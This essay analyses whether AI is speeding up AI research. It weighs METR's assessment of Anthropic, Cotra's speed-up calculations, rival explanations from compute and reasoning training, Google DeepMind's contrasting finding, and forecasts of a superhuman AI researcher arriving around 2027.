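If AI let every researcher at a company do twice as much work, progress would not double, because the company would still have the same chips for experiments and training. Cotra works out how much faster researchers must have become to explain METR's result.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better software must supply all the extra progress:

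required speed-up in software = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / software's usual share of progress

If software normally supplies half of all progress, doubling the total requires software to improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Because METR's figure and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that σ is one, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to make software progress two to three times as fast through labour alone. Doubling their productivity would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast. If software supplies half of overall progress, overall progress would then be about 1.2 times as fast.

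The table uses the same formulas to calculate how much researchers' work would have to speed up at the start of the acceleration to produce each of METR's figures. It assumes that half of progress comes from software.

| Overall pace compared with before | If AI causes 80% of the acceleration | If AI causes half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers included) | 2.7 times | 2 times |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 6 times | 3.6 times |
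| 2.8 times (top of the interval) | 15 times | 7.8 times |

Staying at the faster pace is harder still, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the growth equation used earlier, suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and software normally doubles in efficiency once a year. To triple that pace, AI must at first speed up researchers' work about 6-fold. After a year at the tripled pace, software is four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and maintaining the pace requires a speed-up of about 20-fold.

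Cotra guesses that the speed-up needed today is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. A tenfold speed-up is as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for every day that passed outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. Cotra notes that the company's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which is surprisingly close to the guess. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because modest changes to the inputs move the required speed-up between 2-fold and 15-fold.

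The calculation can be used to argue against METR's conclusion as well as for it. If AI has kept progress at twice its old pace for months, it must have made researchers several times as fast and must still be speeding them up. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has a reason to look for other causes of the faster progress.

### Better training methods or more chips?

One possible explanation is the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short forum posts, argues that OpenAI's models drove this earlier acceleration. They improved about twice as fast from then on and took the lead, so they set the trend for the best models. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but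 did so by about the same amount in late 2025.

On this account, each company sped up once, at a different time, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice and ending up four times as fast. Hardly anyone attributed the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, since agents were poor then, so it is reasonable to ask why Anthropic's should be attributed to them. The scores also look like a straight line that suddenly became steeper and then stayed straight, whereas a growing feedback loop would make the line keep getting steeper.

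Changes in who leads can make growth appear to accelerate in other data too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and the total sped up mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

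Any answer METR has is presumably in the redacted evidence. Its guess of 80% applies to the *current* pace, and METR accepts that other factors helped at the start. A new training method could have started the acceleration, and AI labour could have kept it going after the first gains ran out. Without the figures for each stage of training, outsiders can't distinguish that sequence from a late start on reasoning training.

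Experiment compute is another candidate. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company also uses chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

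pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples research labour and the company also triples research compute, software progress becomes three times as fast. Tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast. Allowing for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli finds that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

It is fair to say that AI also caused the extra spending on chips in 2026, because it made those chips worth buying. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen on fixed hardware, so a company couldn't buy more chips. If much of the recent speed-up needed extra compute for experiments, it overstates what AI researchers would achieve without that compute.

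In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same year. He argues that progress has roughly doubled while the growth of compute has not accelerated, so the strictest views about bottlenecks must be wrong. If a shortage of experiments tightly constrained research, extra labour would have made little difference. His argument would rule out the version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate in which σ is about zero.

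His inference relies on the claim that Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew along with its AI labour, the doubling is compatible with a low σ. Anthropic knows how much compute its experiments used in each month of 2025 and 2026, and publishing those figures would do more to settle this disagreement than further analysis of test scores. METR had planned to check how the company divides its compute between improving its models and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

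### Google DeepMind found no such acceleration

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some components of the research, with people still involved.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose writing code takes a third of researchers' time and AI reduces that time to zero. Researchers would then get 1.5 times as much done. Under Cotra's assumptions, software progress would become about 1.2 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. A company could therefore hand all its coding to AI and struggle to detect any change in a noisy index of its models' abilities.

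Anthropic's very different result is harder to explain, because both it and Google DeepMind have capable models of their own. Perhaps Anthropic's staff get more out of AI, either because its agents are better at research or because staff use them for more of the work. This explanation fits METR's judgement best, and it implies that Google DeepMind would see the same acceleration once its researchers reached a similar level of use.

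Another possible explanation is that Google adopted reasoning training earlier than Anthropic. Google's faster progress would then already be part of the baseline, and its recent trend would look steady. This is a conjecture, because Nostalgebraist's comparison covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. If true, it would weaken the case for a fast takeoff the most, because much of Anthropic's acceleration would be a delayed version of a speedup its rivals had already had.

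The companies may also be measuring different things. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and how performance on these relates to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Epoch AI warned that the 2024 acceleration may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Such tasks would count for more in an assessment of the whole path from a research idea to a finished model.

Finally, outsiders assessed Anthropic while Google DeepMind assessed itself, which is a reason to give METR's figure somewhat more weight, even with the redactions. But the two results don't have to be averaged. METR's estimate of 1.4 across all developers is what one would expect if one company had sped up a great deal and the rest only a little.

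### How much of the research does AI do?

The companies also publish figures on their own use of AI, which has risen very quickly. According to Patel, Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that the 10% of its researchers who use AI most increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth in early summer to more than $7,000 by late August. At $50 an hour, $7,000 would pay 17 professionals for an eight-hour day.

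Neither number measures research output. OpenAI's measures an input, and a researcher who runs ten agents on the same problem uses ten times as much as one who runs a single agent, even if the answer is no better. Anthropic's figure depends on what counts as leading a piece of work. METR's forecasting model started from a guess that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, while Anthropic's figure was still under 1% in February. Both can be right, because AI may be able to do a task without being in charge of it.

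Even at face value, the 26% figure is too small to explain a doubling. Under the rule in Davidson's simulation, having AI take over 26% of tasks completely multiplies output by between 1.35 and 2.5. METR's main estimate requires output to be multiplied by about six, if AI causes 80% of the acceleration. The rest of the increase would have to come from AI's help with the three quarters of the work that people still lead.

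Forecasts from the 26% depend heavily on the curve used. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude would lead all of the work by about February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two data points would have Claude leading more than 90% of the work by February 2027. Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, falls between these, with Claude leading the research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly coming near full automation by the end of that year.

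According to older figures from Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output had been flat until 2025, when Claude began to run code itself, and climbed more steeply in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

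Surveys of staff have worse problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which included a survey of how employees used Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

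Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses another such claim. It asks Anthropic to state precisely what kind of speed-up the company and its leaders believe in, and suggests that a third party run the surveys and interviews. If employees mean that they finish four times as many pieces of work, including some they wouldn't have bothered with before, the effect on progress could be small. If they mean that AI quadruples the speed of everything they do, the pace of software progress would double by Cotra's square-root rule.

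The informal 12-fold figure should get the same treatment. It comes from people who enjoy working with these systems and can't know how the year would have gone without them. It is some evidence of the direction of change but a very weak basis for extrapolation, and one of the forecasts below extrapolates from it.

### The case for an explosion in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. They also put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI, able to automate all white-collar work, arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

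They began by separating AI's contribution from the rest. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, an excess of 0.9, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. AI alone was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In their scenario *AI 2027*, a speed-up of that size came five months later. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
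|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
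| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

For the last method, the group started with a simulation it had already run many times with different settings. It kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and looked at what happened next. In those runs AI already has good research taste, typically equal to a median researcher's by September 2026, and further automation makes progress even faster.

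Very few runs pass this test, since even with Kokotajlo's settings the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by that date. An observation this unlikely may mean that the model's rare fast runs are right, or that the model is wrong in a way that makes all its runs misleading. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but could not reach strong conclusions. A model in which AI has the taste of a median researcher is also in some tension with METR's report that AI can't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training.

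The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of them start from the same few numbers. The group also tried requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which made the predictions somewhat slower. A simple extrapolation shows how much depends on the speed-ups used for May and November 2026. If the speed-up rose from 1.2 to 1.7 between those months, the amount above 1 grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7. At that rate, AI would make progress about 3.5 times as fast by May 2027 and almost ten times as fast by November 2027. If AI caused only half of the rise from 1.2 to 1.7, the speed-up in November 2026 would be 1.45, and the same calculation would give about 2 in May 2027 and 3.3 in November 2027.

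This forecast depends mainly on the link in the chain of costs from better models to more and better research labour. It assumes that AI will keep improving at the research skills that people still supply, especially choosing experiments, and that a shortage of compute for experiments won't slow progress first. Cotra's argument depends on the same link. If a better model helps researchers build the next one sooner, the acceleration compounds, and the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra claims this only if the acceleration compounds, and evidence from one year at one company can't establish that it does.

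### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Patel changed his mind about superintelligence within three months in the autumn of 2026. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He cites METR's assessment, but his main argument is AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

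Toby Ord has objected that AI is automating proofs but hasn't shown that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research hardly needs those abilities. Mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures, whereas an AI company mainly wants recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and doesn't much care whether anyone understands why they work. An AI system could find many such recipes through persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields.

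His example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has argued to him that people could have invented it two years earlier because the main ideas were already in circulation. An AI system that had read everything and could keep trying combinations might have found it sooner. This supports the claim that AI can find good ideas by combining known ones. It is weaker evidence that AI could fit a decade of progress into one year, because that would require many discoveries of similar size to be within reach, and the example brings only one forward by two years.

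Patel's conclusion depends on the resources needed to check an idea, which can be far greater for a training recipe than for a proof. If small trials are usually reliable, AI research may well follow mathematics. If they aren't, AI can produce promising recipes much faster than a company can find out which ones work.

### Doubts about the explosion

METR's findings make Davidson much more confident that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Lifland and colleagues draw these two conclusions together.

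He divides the feedback loop into three links. The first, from a more capable model to more research labour, looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in ability greatly increased useful labour. The second, from labour to total research effort, looks somewhat stronger, but a compute shortage could still slow research later, particularly if many improvements appear only at larger scales. The third, from research effort to better models, looks slightly stronger, since some recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find rather than from extra effort.

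The third link is difficult for sceptics because anyone who denies that AI labour caused the acceleration still has to explain why models are improving faster. If each unit of research now achieves more, returns to research are higher than the old estimates implied, which makes an explosion more likely once AI does the research. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the gain was a one-off, as nostalgebraist's account of reasoning training suggests, or that extra experiment compute caused the acceleration.

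Davidson concludes that an explosion could happen but is far from inevitable. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. The first link would then be strong and the second weak, since a company would have enormous amounts of research labour but would get a single large increase in speed from it.

Ege Erdil, who put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about 20% in his November debate with Kokotajlo, has worked most on the third link. He and his colleagues estimated the returns to research from a noisy historical record. METR's assessment adds one company and one year to that record, and Anthropic has not released the figures that would show how much effort went into the research.
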